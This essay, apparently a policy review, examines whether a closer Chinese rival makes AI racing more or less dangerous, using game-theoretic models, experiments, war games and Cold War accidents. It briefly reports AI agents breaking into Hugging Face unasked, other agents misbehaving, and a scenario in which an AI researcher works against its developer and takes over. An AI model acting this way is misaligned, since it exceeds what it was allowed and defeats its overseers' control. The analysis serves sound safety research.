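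A laboratory slows down only if an extra month of delay reduces risk by enough. Gan gives the threshold as Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three laboratories, the threshold is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. If one rule bound all three, none could get ahead by hurrying and each would take the whole danger into account, so the threshold would fall to r, or 0.25%. A racing laboratory therefore needs 33 times as much reduction in risk to accept a month's delay.

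In Gan's main scenario, racing laboratories go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule for all the laboratories stretches this to 69 months and cuts the chance to 6%. One laboratory slowing down alone achieves only 27% of that risk reduction. These comparisons are more useful than the racing figures, which are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would behave as they do in that scenario.

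In the model, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two laboratories to 75% with three and 81% with four. The laboratories are all equally capable, so the model doesn't directly show what happens when a distant rival gets closer. But its rule for awarding the prize implies that, with two contestants, an extra month's head start helps most when they are level. It adds about 1.9 percentage points to the chance of winning, compared with 0.7 for a contestant that already has a 90% chance. Closeness makes speed more valuable here for the same reason as in *Racing to the Precipice*.

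If three American laboratories already race this hard without any foreign rival, China catching up may add little to their speed. The main effect could be to make the US government less willing to impose a common rule on them.

### A catastrophe that deters nobody

In the invented game, a high enough risk stops the race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion for two states deciding when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I and wins a prize V if the system is safe, which has probability π (a different quantity from Gan's π). If the system isn't safe, both states suffer a loss D. When the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

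- first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- second: −(1 − π)D

The loss from catastrophe is the same whichever state deploys first, so however large that loss is, a state does better by being first whenever V is greater than I/π. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only when V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because in it each state deploys even though it expects to lose by deploying.

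To see how wide the region can be, suppose the system has a 90% chance of being safe, deployment costs 9 and catastrophe costs 900. A state then deploys once the prize is worth 10, although deployment breaks even on average only when the prize is worth 110. Doubling the cost of catastrophe raises the break-even prize to 210 but still leaves the state willing to deploy at 10, so a greater danger widens the region without deterring deployment.

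Tan adds that each side may think itself the more careful one. The loss from a catastrophe then no longer cancels out and instead favours haste, because the worse the catastrophe, the more important it seems to deploy before the careless rival does. In the example, a state that thought its own system 90% likely to be safe and its rival's 89% would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. This is a serious worry for the United States and China, since officials and companies on each side can easily persuade themselves that the other is reckless.

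But the cancellation depends on the model's assumption that somebody always deploys. A state chooses only whether to go first or second, so holding back does not reduce the risk of catastrophe. In the invented game, if the risk is 10% whether one country races or both do, the expected loss from catastrophe also cancels when the rival races, because it is the same for racing and pausing. It does not cancel when the rival pauses, because pausing too would avoid it.

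A study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, found that cooperation could be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeded the advantage of being first. Tan recognises that their players choose before the race begins, whereas the players in Tan's model are already in it. The disagreement is therefore about whether the United States and China can still both stop. Tan places today's race inside the suicide region as an illustration, without measuring the prize or the danger.

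If reliable monitoring shows that the other side is years from deploying anything, the leader can ignore the race and test its system properly, but it loses that freedom as the follower catches up. As a remedy, Tan proposes guaranteeing the loser part of the prize. In the example above, the loser's guaranteed share would have to be nearly half for the states to wait as long as their joint interest required.

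### Slowing down together

The games so far involve one decision each. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a standstill to full speed. Safety research and institutions advance at a steady rate, g, which is slower than full speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety has reached. Beyond that level, there is a chance of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. To "pace" is to advance at g, keeping level with safety.

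Each firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on how these compare with the hazard, the rate at which racing from the safe level brings disaster:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot keep up permanent pacing and they race.
- If it is between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and constant racing is not.

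With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the two dividing lines are at 0.5 and 1. The three ranges they separate resemble the three rows of the invented game. The middle range exists only because of rivalry, since the two lines would coincide if β were zero. In that range both firms would rather pace, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. In one example from the paper, a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, and ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start.

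This model gives more reason for optimism about a close follower than the others do. In the pacing outcome, the firm behind runs at full speed until it catches up, and the leader may slow down to let it. Once they are level, both hold back and advance only as fast as safety does. A narrower gap makes the leader more willing to wait, which is one reason the follower hurries. If safety is too far behind, this fails because the leader prefers to keep its lead and accept the danger.

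Each firm's threat to resume racing if the other speeds up also supports the pacing, because a return to racing would erase the gain. Only a rival capable of racing can make such a threat. In the invented game, China's threat is believable at parity but not at w = 0.1, where China would do worse by racing than by giving way.

Applying this to governments needs care. Fudenberg and Koh built the model for profit-maximising firms, and they say only, in a footnote, that it might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A firm that lets a competitor catch up loses some profit, but a government may fear losing its independence. The model also leaves out the possibility of a decisive strategic advantage, which could make a temporary lead permanent.

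### What a rival can hide

Pausing is harder when a country can make progress in secret. Suppose two equally advanced countries have agreed to pause, and the risks are the lowest in the table. A country that cheats gets +45 if the other finds out too late, but −100 if the other finds out in time to race. On average, cheating brings a gain unless the chance of timely discovery is above 31%. With the middle risks, racing alone brings −10 even if nobody notices, so neither country has a reason to cheat on a partner it trusts. Whether inspectors could detect cheating that reliably is a separate question.

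Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern when firms keep new models private for a time before release. A firm that secretly races during this delay gains a lead of (1 − g) times its length. With g = ½, a year of secrecy yields a lead worth six months of full-speed work. If the hazard is low, pacing fails however short the delay is. If the hazard is high, pacing can survive any delay, and at hazards in between, it can survive delays only up to a certain length. American companies already keep models private before release, so if China were closer behind, each side would have more reason to worry about the other's unreleased models.

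*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, models firms that stop for good and learn only later whether their rival has stopped. Slow detection can keep both firms racing forever, because neither gains by stopping alone, even though disaster is then certain eventually. They also race to disaster in every stable outcome if each thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can prevent an early stop, because each firm waits for the other to go first, and only much faster detection restores it. This paper, too, is about firms and mentions countries only in a footnote.

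*Racing to the Precipice* finds that knowing about a rival's progress increases the danger. This seems to contradict the findings above, but differences in what the players learn, and when, explain most of the conflict. Its teams choose their precautions only once and cannot respond to each other later, so learning that the race is close can only lead them to cut more corners. Firms that can change speed can slow down when they see that a rival has done so.

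A government would want inspections to show whether its rival is keeping a pause without showing that the rival is about to win, but they may reveal both. Tan predicts that good monitoring would calm the early part of a race and then cause a sprint at the end, when the country behind sees that it is about to lose and deploys an unsafe system first.

A closer rival also leaves less time to react. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, with the follower six months behind the leader. The follower makes most of its progress by learning from the leader, so it would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. If it had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it from secretly advancing would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. In this model, China's shortage of chips makes a pause easier to police than its six-month lag alone would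 suggest. The scenario is illustrative, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

### Two players, a known risk and one prize

The two-country games treat the United States and China as single players, each with one set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of their model, noting that an American president's party also has to win an election every four years. A short-term interest in growth may therefore outweigh a long-term national interest in pausing. China's government and its leading AI companies seem to have different aims, so it isn't clear that "China races" describes anyone's decision. If Beijing isn't racing, greater Chinese capability isn't enough to turn the first case of the invented game into the second, because something must also persuade the government to compete.

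The game also assumes that the players know the risk, but estimates of it cover every row of the table. Roussel and colleagues use 15%. Gan reports results for 75% and 25%, and cites surveys in which the typical AI researcher gives 5 to 10%. These estimates aren't all for the same event, but they differ enough that one reasonable government could race while another stops.

The two governments may also disagree about the risks. Suppose they are equally capable, but Washington believes the lowest risks in the table and Beijing the highest. China then pauses whatever America does, and America races alone. Washington expects a payoff of +45, so it sees no reason to sign an agreement. The hopeful argument needs China's caution and strength to work together, but here they don't, because a rival that would never race puts no pressure on America to stop. China could still help by using evidence,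 rather than its power, to convince Washington that the danger is greater than it thought.

Finally, most of these models award one large prize to one winner, and the result is very sensitive to the size of that prize. In the invented game with the lowest risks, if the gain from winning and the loss from losing both fall from 100 to below about 53, each country pauses whatever the other does. If losing instead meant a loss of 500 and winning still brought 100, each of two evenly matched countries would race if the other did, even with the highest risks (−440 from racing against −600 from pausing). Beliefs about what the winner would do to the loser can therefore matter as much as beliefs about AI.

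The race may also have no single finish line. Roussel and colleagues point out that the losing country might still build its own superintelligence, which would expose everyone to the danger a second time. The follower's choice to stop would then matter even after the leader had succeeded safely. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, each country can slow down a little and see whether the other does the same.

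## Whether an American lead buys time for safety

The main argument against welcoming China's rise is that an American lead would give American developers time to make their systems safe. Suppose an American laboratory is months ahead and discovers that its newest system deceives its makers. It can stop, find out why and repair the fault before any Chinese developer reaches the same point. If a Chinese rival were only weeks behind, the laboratory would have to choose between fixing the system and staying ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of this argument in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*: "Every month of lead will matter for safety too."

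For a lead to buy time for safety, America must have one, know roughly how long it is, choose to use it for safety, and reduce risk by doing so. There is good evidence of a lead, since the best Chinese models are probably six to nine months behind on the hardest work. The other three conditions are much less certain.

### Slowing down within the lead

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), based a policy proposal on this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He was alarmed that AI was doing more of the work of building its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that summer without being asked to. He proposed that developers slow down without stopping. Each would let outside evaluators work inside the company, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Developers in democratic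 countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and their governments would try to persuade authoritarian countries to join.

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models give researchers plenty to study, and he believes "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

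In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei wrote that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead. He therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible". According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he asked policymakers to keep advanced chips from China, crack down on smuggling and stop unauthorised distillation.

The lead is shorter than the time he wants. If it is six months and China keeps its speed, American developers could stop for six months before China caught up. They could instead work at half speed for twelve months, but that would also delay their progress by only six months. Unless China slows down as well, they cannot delay by more than their lead without falling behind.

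If America slowed down, China might slow down too without meaning to, because it would have less to copy. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts America's lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if America halted. That would provide only the lower end of Amodei's "year or two", and America would have to use up its whole lead to get it.

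### A three-month pause

Suppose an American developer has a six-month lead, stops work on more capable models for three months, and then resumes at its old speed. How much of the lead remains depends on what China does during the pause.

| During the three-month pause | Position at the end |
|---|---|
| China keeps its usual speed | America 3 months ahead |
| China moves at half speed because it has less to copy | America 4.5 months ahead |
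| China keeps its usual speed and gains two extra months through distillation | America 1 month ahead |
| China steals the best American model on the first day | China about 1.6 months ahead |

The two-month figure for distillation is invented. The last row uses an estimate from *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart and might do research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. At that ratio, China would make about 1.6 months' worth of American progress after the theft while the American developer paused. The American developer would then need a little over three months to catch up after resuming.

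With a lead of only two months, the same pause would leave China a month ahead, even in the simplest case, with no theft. The closer China is behind, the less time an American developer has to pause without losing its lead. If China led by six months, Beijing would have time to pause, and an American developer catching up would take that time away.

Theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters) would wipe out the lead whether or not America had paused. Parrack calls a lead that is open to theft or copying "functionally illusory" and, citing a 2024 RAND report, says that American developers are not on track to protect themselves against a state's spies. The risk of theft is therefore a poor argument for racing. AI Futures Project suggests that slowing work on capabilities while speeding up work on security could even leave America with a larger lead by the time AI surpasses human ability.

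Distillation usually requires access to a released model, so its effect depends on what developers release. ChinaTalk considers a rule that would let American companies keep building but make them hold each new model back for an extra six months of testing. Chinese companies would get new material to copy six months later, so the gap might hardly change. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its newer defences have cut the data distillers can harvest by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. Even when a company hides a model's reasoning, customers can still see much of what the model does when it writes and tests code.

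A follower that depends on copying may also struggle to overtake the leader. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese news report that Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, told his AI staff that distilling Anthropic's Claude could keep closing the gap but would hardly let them overtake. If so, a short American pause is less dangerous than simply extrapolating China's recent progress would suggest.

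### What safety rules cost

A pause would set American developers back more than other safety measures would. In late 2025, Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published in Astral Codex Ten, estimated the cost of much milder measures, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These bills mostly required large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could cause mass casualties.

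He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that do similar tests, at $5 million and $15 million. He assumed $25 million for a big company, which would pay higher salaries. Training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would raise this to about 1%. He allowed another 1% for later demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. Together, these costs would reduce an American model's compute from 10 times that of China's best model to about 9.8 times.

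Alexander thought a tenfold advantage in compute was worth a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of the advantage adds the same amount of time, losing 2% of compute would shorten the lead by three to six days. On the same assumption, selling China enough chips to cut the advantage from tenfold to twofold would shorten it by 8 to 17 months. This is why he found it odd that some officials opposed safety rules for fear of China while supporting chip sales.

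Several readers of Astral Codex Ten thought the 1% estimate was far too low. One said that tracking the location of chips would mean redesigning how companies sell them and run data centres. Another pointed out that some campaigners want to cap training runs at the compute used for the previous generation, a rule whose cost would grow with every new data centre. Alexander considered the case in which his estimate was ten times too low and there were ten such rules. The cost of training would then roughly double, which on his scale would take four to seven months off the present American lead, or about all of it.

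Alexander's estimate is persuasive for the bills he examined, but it also weakens the case for needing a long lead. If useful safety work delays a developer by a few days, the developer can do it and stay ahead of a rival only weeks behind, and a somewhat stronger China would not prevent it. A long lead matters for safety work that takes months, such as finding out why a model deceives people and training a replacement, but his estimate does not cover such work.

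Parrack proposes that American laboratories devote some of their compute to safety instead of slowing down. A laboratory with 3.5 times its Chinese counterpart's compute could match that counterpart's research speed with less than 30% of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. Parrack acknowledges the objection that China might pool its companies' chips while America could not. A Chinese company that also copied others' research would move faster than its own compute suggests, so matching it would take more than 30%. But the basic point seems right, since a country with several times as much compute can do safety research and still keep up.

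### Knowing the lead and choosing to spend it

A government can use only the part of a lead that it is sure it has. If American officials believe that they are four to eight months ahead and are determined not to fall behind, they can plan on a delay of at most four months, minus the time they would need to notice a sudden Chinese advance and get their own developers moving again. ChinaTalk estimates that comparisons of released models understate the American lead by about two months, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models private for longer than Chinese companies do. A cautious official might not rely on those two months, since China could have a secret model too.

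Officials may also want to protect the lead rather than use it to slow down for safety. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that America was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". In September 2026 Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026). Companies paused some of their work that year, but only for weeks and after their own agents had misbehaved.

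Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI, because any lead can seem too small. One proposed way to enlarge the lead is to let AI speed up American research, the same process that alarmed Amodei. America would then take the risk now and promise to be careful later. Restricting chip exports avoids that problem, but NDTV reports that Washington has to be cautious because Beijing can restrict rare earths, which American weapons makers need.

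Even a company that is willing to slow down for safety may be unable to use America's lead over China. That lead may be six months, but OpenAI and Anthropic are much closer to each other. In AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, the leading company is in "twin arms races", one against China and one against its American competitors. If it stopped for three months, an American competitor could overtake it long before a Chinese one did. Most of the danger to the public would then remain, as it does in Gan's model when only one laboratory slows down.

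The reply is that the American government could make all the companies slow down together. Alberto observes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies now dominate the frontier, which keeps the number of parties small. Amodei accepts that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and would need government support. AI Futures Project thinks the government could impose a slowdown today with little preparation. For example, it could require each developer to use 70% of its compute for serving customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. A government slowdown answers the objection in principle, but it needs a willing administration, and Trump has refused.

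### What the time would achieve

The best-known story of a lead used well is one of the two endings of *AI 2027*. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain leads its competitors by three to nine months. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AI Frontiers*, by September 2027 OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of an AI researcher called Agent-4, which together make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. OpenBrain then discovers that Agent-4 is working against it. In the other ending, the company carries on anyway, and people eventually lose control.

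In the other, OpenBrain slows down. According to TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025), the United States centralises its compute, outside researchers join the work, and the company switches to designs that leave the AI's step-by-step reasoning readable. People can then catch misalignment as it emerges, and the resulting superintelligence is aligned with a committee of company leaders and officials.

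The story shows how a few months could make a difference, but it is not evidence that they would. Kokotajlo and his colleagues call much of the scenario guesswork and say they are not recommending it. They add in a note that one ending was harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting position. Agent-4's research speed is also less helpful than it looks, because a company that has just caught its AI researchers plotting against it cannot safely rely on them to fix the problem.

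AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo's team runs, has since put illustrative numbers on the benefit. It supposes that at full speed AI would go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at almost everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. If regulators limited the risk each company could run, the chance might fall to around 40% without America losing its lead over China. That limit would still allow each of three companies about a 1% risk of takeover every month. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. If the figures are even roughly right, the lead would let America greatly reduce the risk of takeover, but the remaining risk would still be far too high.

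How a developer uses the time also matters. AI Futures Project would save most of it for the later stages, when mistakes are more dangerous and better models can help with safety research. Waiting is also risky, because a government may change its mind or developers may pass the dangerous point before anyone agrees that they have reached it. A slowdown does not guarantee that developers will do safety research, which regulators find hard to distinguish from work on capabilities. The group therefore wants companies to publish most of the safety research that the rules require, so that if a company used the compute meant for that research to make its models more capable, its competitors would benefit too.

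Slowing down might set a developer back by less than the length of the slowdown. Parrack points out that OpenAI had already lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A steadier developer could avoid some of these setbacks, but nobody has tested whether it would avoid enough of them to keep up with a reckless one.

### Dominance and bargaining

A country whose lead gives it enough time to test its AI systems may also have enough time to use them to dominate everyone else. Some supporters of an American lead want this. One reader of Astral Codex Ten described a general hope that America would regulate itself, use export controls to stay ahead, reach superintelligence first and then perhaps be strong enough to enforce safety worldwide. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react to such an advantage, and why anyone should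 assume that America would still control AI that powerful. In *Panda vs. Eagle*, Brakel (2024) predicts that China and Russia would probably attack first to avoid being subjugated.

A defender of the lead can reply that slowing down for safety shrinks the lead, so a leader that did this would give up some of its chance of dominance. That distinguishes Amodei's policy from simply trying to win, but only while the leader follows it. Even the careful ending of *AI 2027* leaves a small committee in charge of a superintelligence, and Rodriguez and Cox describe the scenario as ending in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

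A long lead can also remove the leading country's reason to negotiate, as it does for America in the race-or-pause game when the risks are low. AI Futures Project replies that slowing down at home could help bring about an agreement, since China might follow and America would gain experience inspecting its own companies. A country that is behind may also welcome a freeze that stops the leader from pulling further away. Both arguments depend on America having already chosen to slow down.

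This objection matters because an agreement could delay superintelligence for much longer than an American lead could. AI Futures Project estimates that America can gain at most a year or so alone, whereas an international agreement could gain years and perhaps decades. The group now proposes a verified US-China agreement that would delay superintelligence until 2040. If the lead gives one year and an agreement gives ten, a stronger China would have to raise the chance of an agreement by more than ten percentage points to provide more time on average. A smaller increase would be enough if America was unlikely to use its lead for safety.

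## Experiments and Cold War cases on rivalry and safety

The race models predict that a close rival tempts developers to give up safety for speed, but they assume that players maximise their payoffs. Real people may be more or less careful. Researchers have tried to test this by having people play simplified AI races for money. Historical records also show what American and Soviet organisations did when each feared the other.

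### A race played for money

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired people online to play rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose simultaneously between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5. The unsafe choice also earned more immediately. If only one player was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 units and the other 0.6. Two unsafe players earned 2 each, and two safe players earned 1 each. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it averaged nine. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

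Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen the unsafe option. With a maximum risk of 60%, a winner who had chosen it in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. The table shows the average earnings these rules imply for a nine-round race, and how often people chose the unsafe option.

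| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe choice against a rival who is always safe | Unsafe choices people made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

Two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones when the risk is lowest, so there is hardly a dilemma, but they lose nearly everything when it is highest. However, a single unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who always plays safe, and it adds little danger even when the maximum risk is 90%.

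The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and based their main analysis on 338. Before the experiment, they publicly registered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%. They also expected people who took more risks in a separate gambling task to be more reckless in the race. Both predictions were wrong. They added the 10% group after seeing the first results. About 69% of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so the fall from 64% to 56% may partly reflect who was playing. The differences between the three groups were no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

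The rival's previous choice was the best predictor of an unsafe choice. A player's odds of choosing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival chose unsafe as after the rival chose safe. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. In the fullest analysis, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose unsafe if both players had just chosen safe, but the estimates showed the opposite if the player had just chosen unsafe. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their predictions had failed, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

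Earlier experiments on contests give the idea some support. Fernández Domingos and Han report that participants often took greater risks when they had little chance of winning. This conflicts with the race-or-pause game, in which a distant follower gives up. One likely reason for the difference is that someone losing a laboratory contest has little left to lose, whereas a country losing an AI race could still suffer from a catastrophe. If China's leaders behaved more like the contestants, China might become more careful as it caught up, even if America became less so.

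Every player in the experiment had a rival, so the results cannot show whether having one makes people act less safely than they would alone. A comparison group racing against a clock for the same prize could have tested that. The setback in the experiment also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas losing control of AI could ruin both countries.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33%, GPT-5.4-nano 54% and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for people. Some models' choices also varied far more with the risk than people's had. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose the unsafe option when the maximum risk was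 10% and almost never did when it was 90%.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Unsafe choices therefore did not rise steadily with the number of rivals, although the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

It is doubtful that the models understood the game. The researchers tested how well one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood it. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22% of the time. In other models, a sentence in the instructions describing the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks changed the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The work is therefore better evidence about how language models respond to instructions than about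 rivalry. The researchers also repeated the original analysis of the human players and got nearly identical figures. This confirms the calculations but adds no new evidence about how people behave, because it used the same players' choices.

### War games and surveys

War games come closer to the decisions governments face. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading technology companies. When research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it in their own decisions. Teams that signed agreements to slow down sometimes kept working in secret.

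The facilitators also noticed that American elections disrupted long-term plans, while the Chinese team was generally "more consistent and rational" in its efforts to reduce risk. Over the years, the facilitators became more willing to accept the idea of China winning an AI race, especially under an agreement that guaranteed the autonomy of Western states.

This impression comes from people who watched many games, but it is weak evidence about how Beijing would behave. None of the in-person sessions took place in China; 21 were in Britain and seven in the United States. The people playing China's leaders were mostly acting out what they imagined those leaders would do. The facilitators had also designed the game, decided what happened when players tried something unusual, and filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They did not compare games in which China was weak with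 games in which it was strong.

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a 2019 experiment that tested how different messages affected Americans' views on AI. A message that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China did little to change people's views. A warning that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war had more effect, reducing agreement with more military AI spending by 27%. However, each message came in a short news article that people read only once.

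More recent polls suggest that Americans already think China is strong in AI. In July 2026, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* reported that Americans were three times as likely to call China more advanced in AI as to call the United States more advanced, though many were unsure. Most tests of the models show the opposite. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) found that 72% of Americans rated their country's leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10 in importance. Yet in an April 2026 poll reported in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead. The polls used different samples and questions, but together they make it unlikely that fear of China alone would turn the American public against safety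 rules.

None of these people can stand in for a state very well. Someone playing online for a few pounds risks only half an hour of their time, and a voter answering a poll doesn't have to act on the answer. A government has rival departments, secret intelligence and memories of past wars, and its leaders may believe that losing would end the country's independence. Leaders also have advisers and time to think, so they could be more or less reckless than an online player. The experiments can show that people often match a rival's risk-taking, but not how strongly governments would do so.

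### Armed bombers and warhead locks

In the early 1960s the US Air Force began keeping several B-52 bombers armed with hydrogen bombs in the air at all times, so that a surprise Soviet attack could not destroy all its bombers on the ground. These constant flights meant that an aircraft carrying nuclear weapons would eventually crash.

On 17 January 1966, a B-52 collided with the tanker refuelling it above Palomares, a village in southern Spain, and seven airmen died. The bomber was carrying four hydrogen bombs. Two hit the ground hard enough to set off their conventional explosives, which scattered plutonium over farmland. One fell into the sea, and the US Navy needed about 80 days to recover it. Two years later, another B-52 caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near Thule, an American base in Greenland. One airman died, and the conventional explosives in all four of its bombs went off.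 Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion, partly because the designers had built the bombs so that explosives going off at a single point would not start one.

After Palomares, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara wanted to end the flights, but military commanders objected and a smaller number continued. The Air Force stopped them only after Thule. Weapons laboratories later developed explosives that are much harder to set off in a crash or fire, and better electrical safeguards. In *Command and Control* (2013), the journalist Eric Schlosser describes how engineers spent years trying to persuade the Air Force to fit such safeguards to older bombs.

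The flights also show that being ahead does not automatically make a country careful. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* describes the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was overtaking them in nuclear missiles. By the early 1960s they knew that America was ahead, but the armed flights continued for several more years because Washington still feared a surprise attack.

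The United States also had to weigh safety against readiness when it put locks on its warheads. These locks, called permissive action links, prevent anyone from arming a weapon without a code. In 1960 members of Congress visited NATO bases in Europe and were alarmed by how little prevented allied crews from taking control of the American bombs they would carry. President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in June 1962. Some commanders feared that the codes would be unavailable when they needed them, and the Navy's submarine missiles had no comparable locks throughout the Cold War. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, later claimed that the Air Force had set the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, which would have made them useless as a safeguard, but the Air Force denied this.

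### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

In May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, Kennedy set the goal of landing an American on the Moon before the decade ended. On 27 January 1967, a fire killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee while they were rehearsing a launch inside the first crewed Apollo spacecraft. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, in which many materials burn fiercely, and there was a lot of nylon and other flammable material inside. The hatch opened inwards, so the pressure in the cabin held it shut. NASA had not classed the test as dangerous because the rocket carried no fuel.

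NASA flew no crews for the next 20 months. It replaced much of the flammable material, designed a hatch that opened outwards within seconds, and added nitrogen to the cabin air on the launch pad. Despite this long delay for safety, America still reached the Moon first, in July 1969.

The Soviet Union also rushed. By April 1967 it had not sent anyone into space for two years, during which America had flown ten crews. All three uncrewed tests of the new Soyuz spacecraft had gone badly wrong. Soviet leaders nevertheless approved a flight by Vladimir Komarov, who was supposed to meet a second spacecraft in orbit. One of the spacecraft's solar panels failed to open soon after launch, and controllers cut the mission short. Komarov's parachutes then failed, and he died when the capsule hit the ground on 24 April. Soviet engineers changed the parachute system and flew several more uncrewed tests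 before sending up another cosmonaut in October 1968.

Both countries therefore stopped flying crews for much of the same period, without agreeing to. Each stopped because its own accident had exposed faults it could not ignore. Both were able to correct the faults and try again, which might not be possible after a loss of control over AI.

Rivalry was not the only cause. NASA used pure oxygen partly because a system with one gas was lighter and simpler, and people had become complacent because every earlier crew had flown in it without a fire. Secrecy may also have contributed. In 1961 a Soviet trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, died after a fire in an oxygen-rich chamber, and the Soviet Union hid his death until 1986. NASA already knew that oxygen was dangerous, so news of his death might have changed nothing, but it would have been a more vivid warning than a laboratory test.

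### A weapons programme that banned itself

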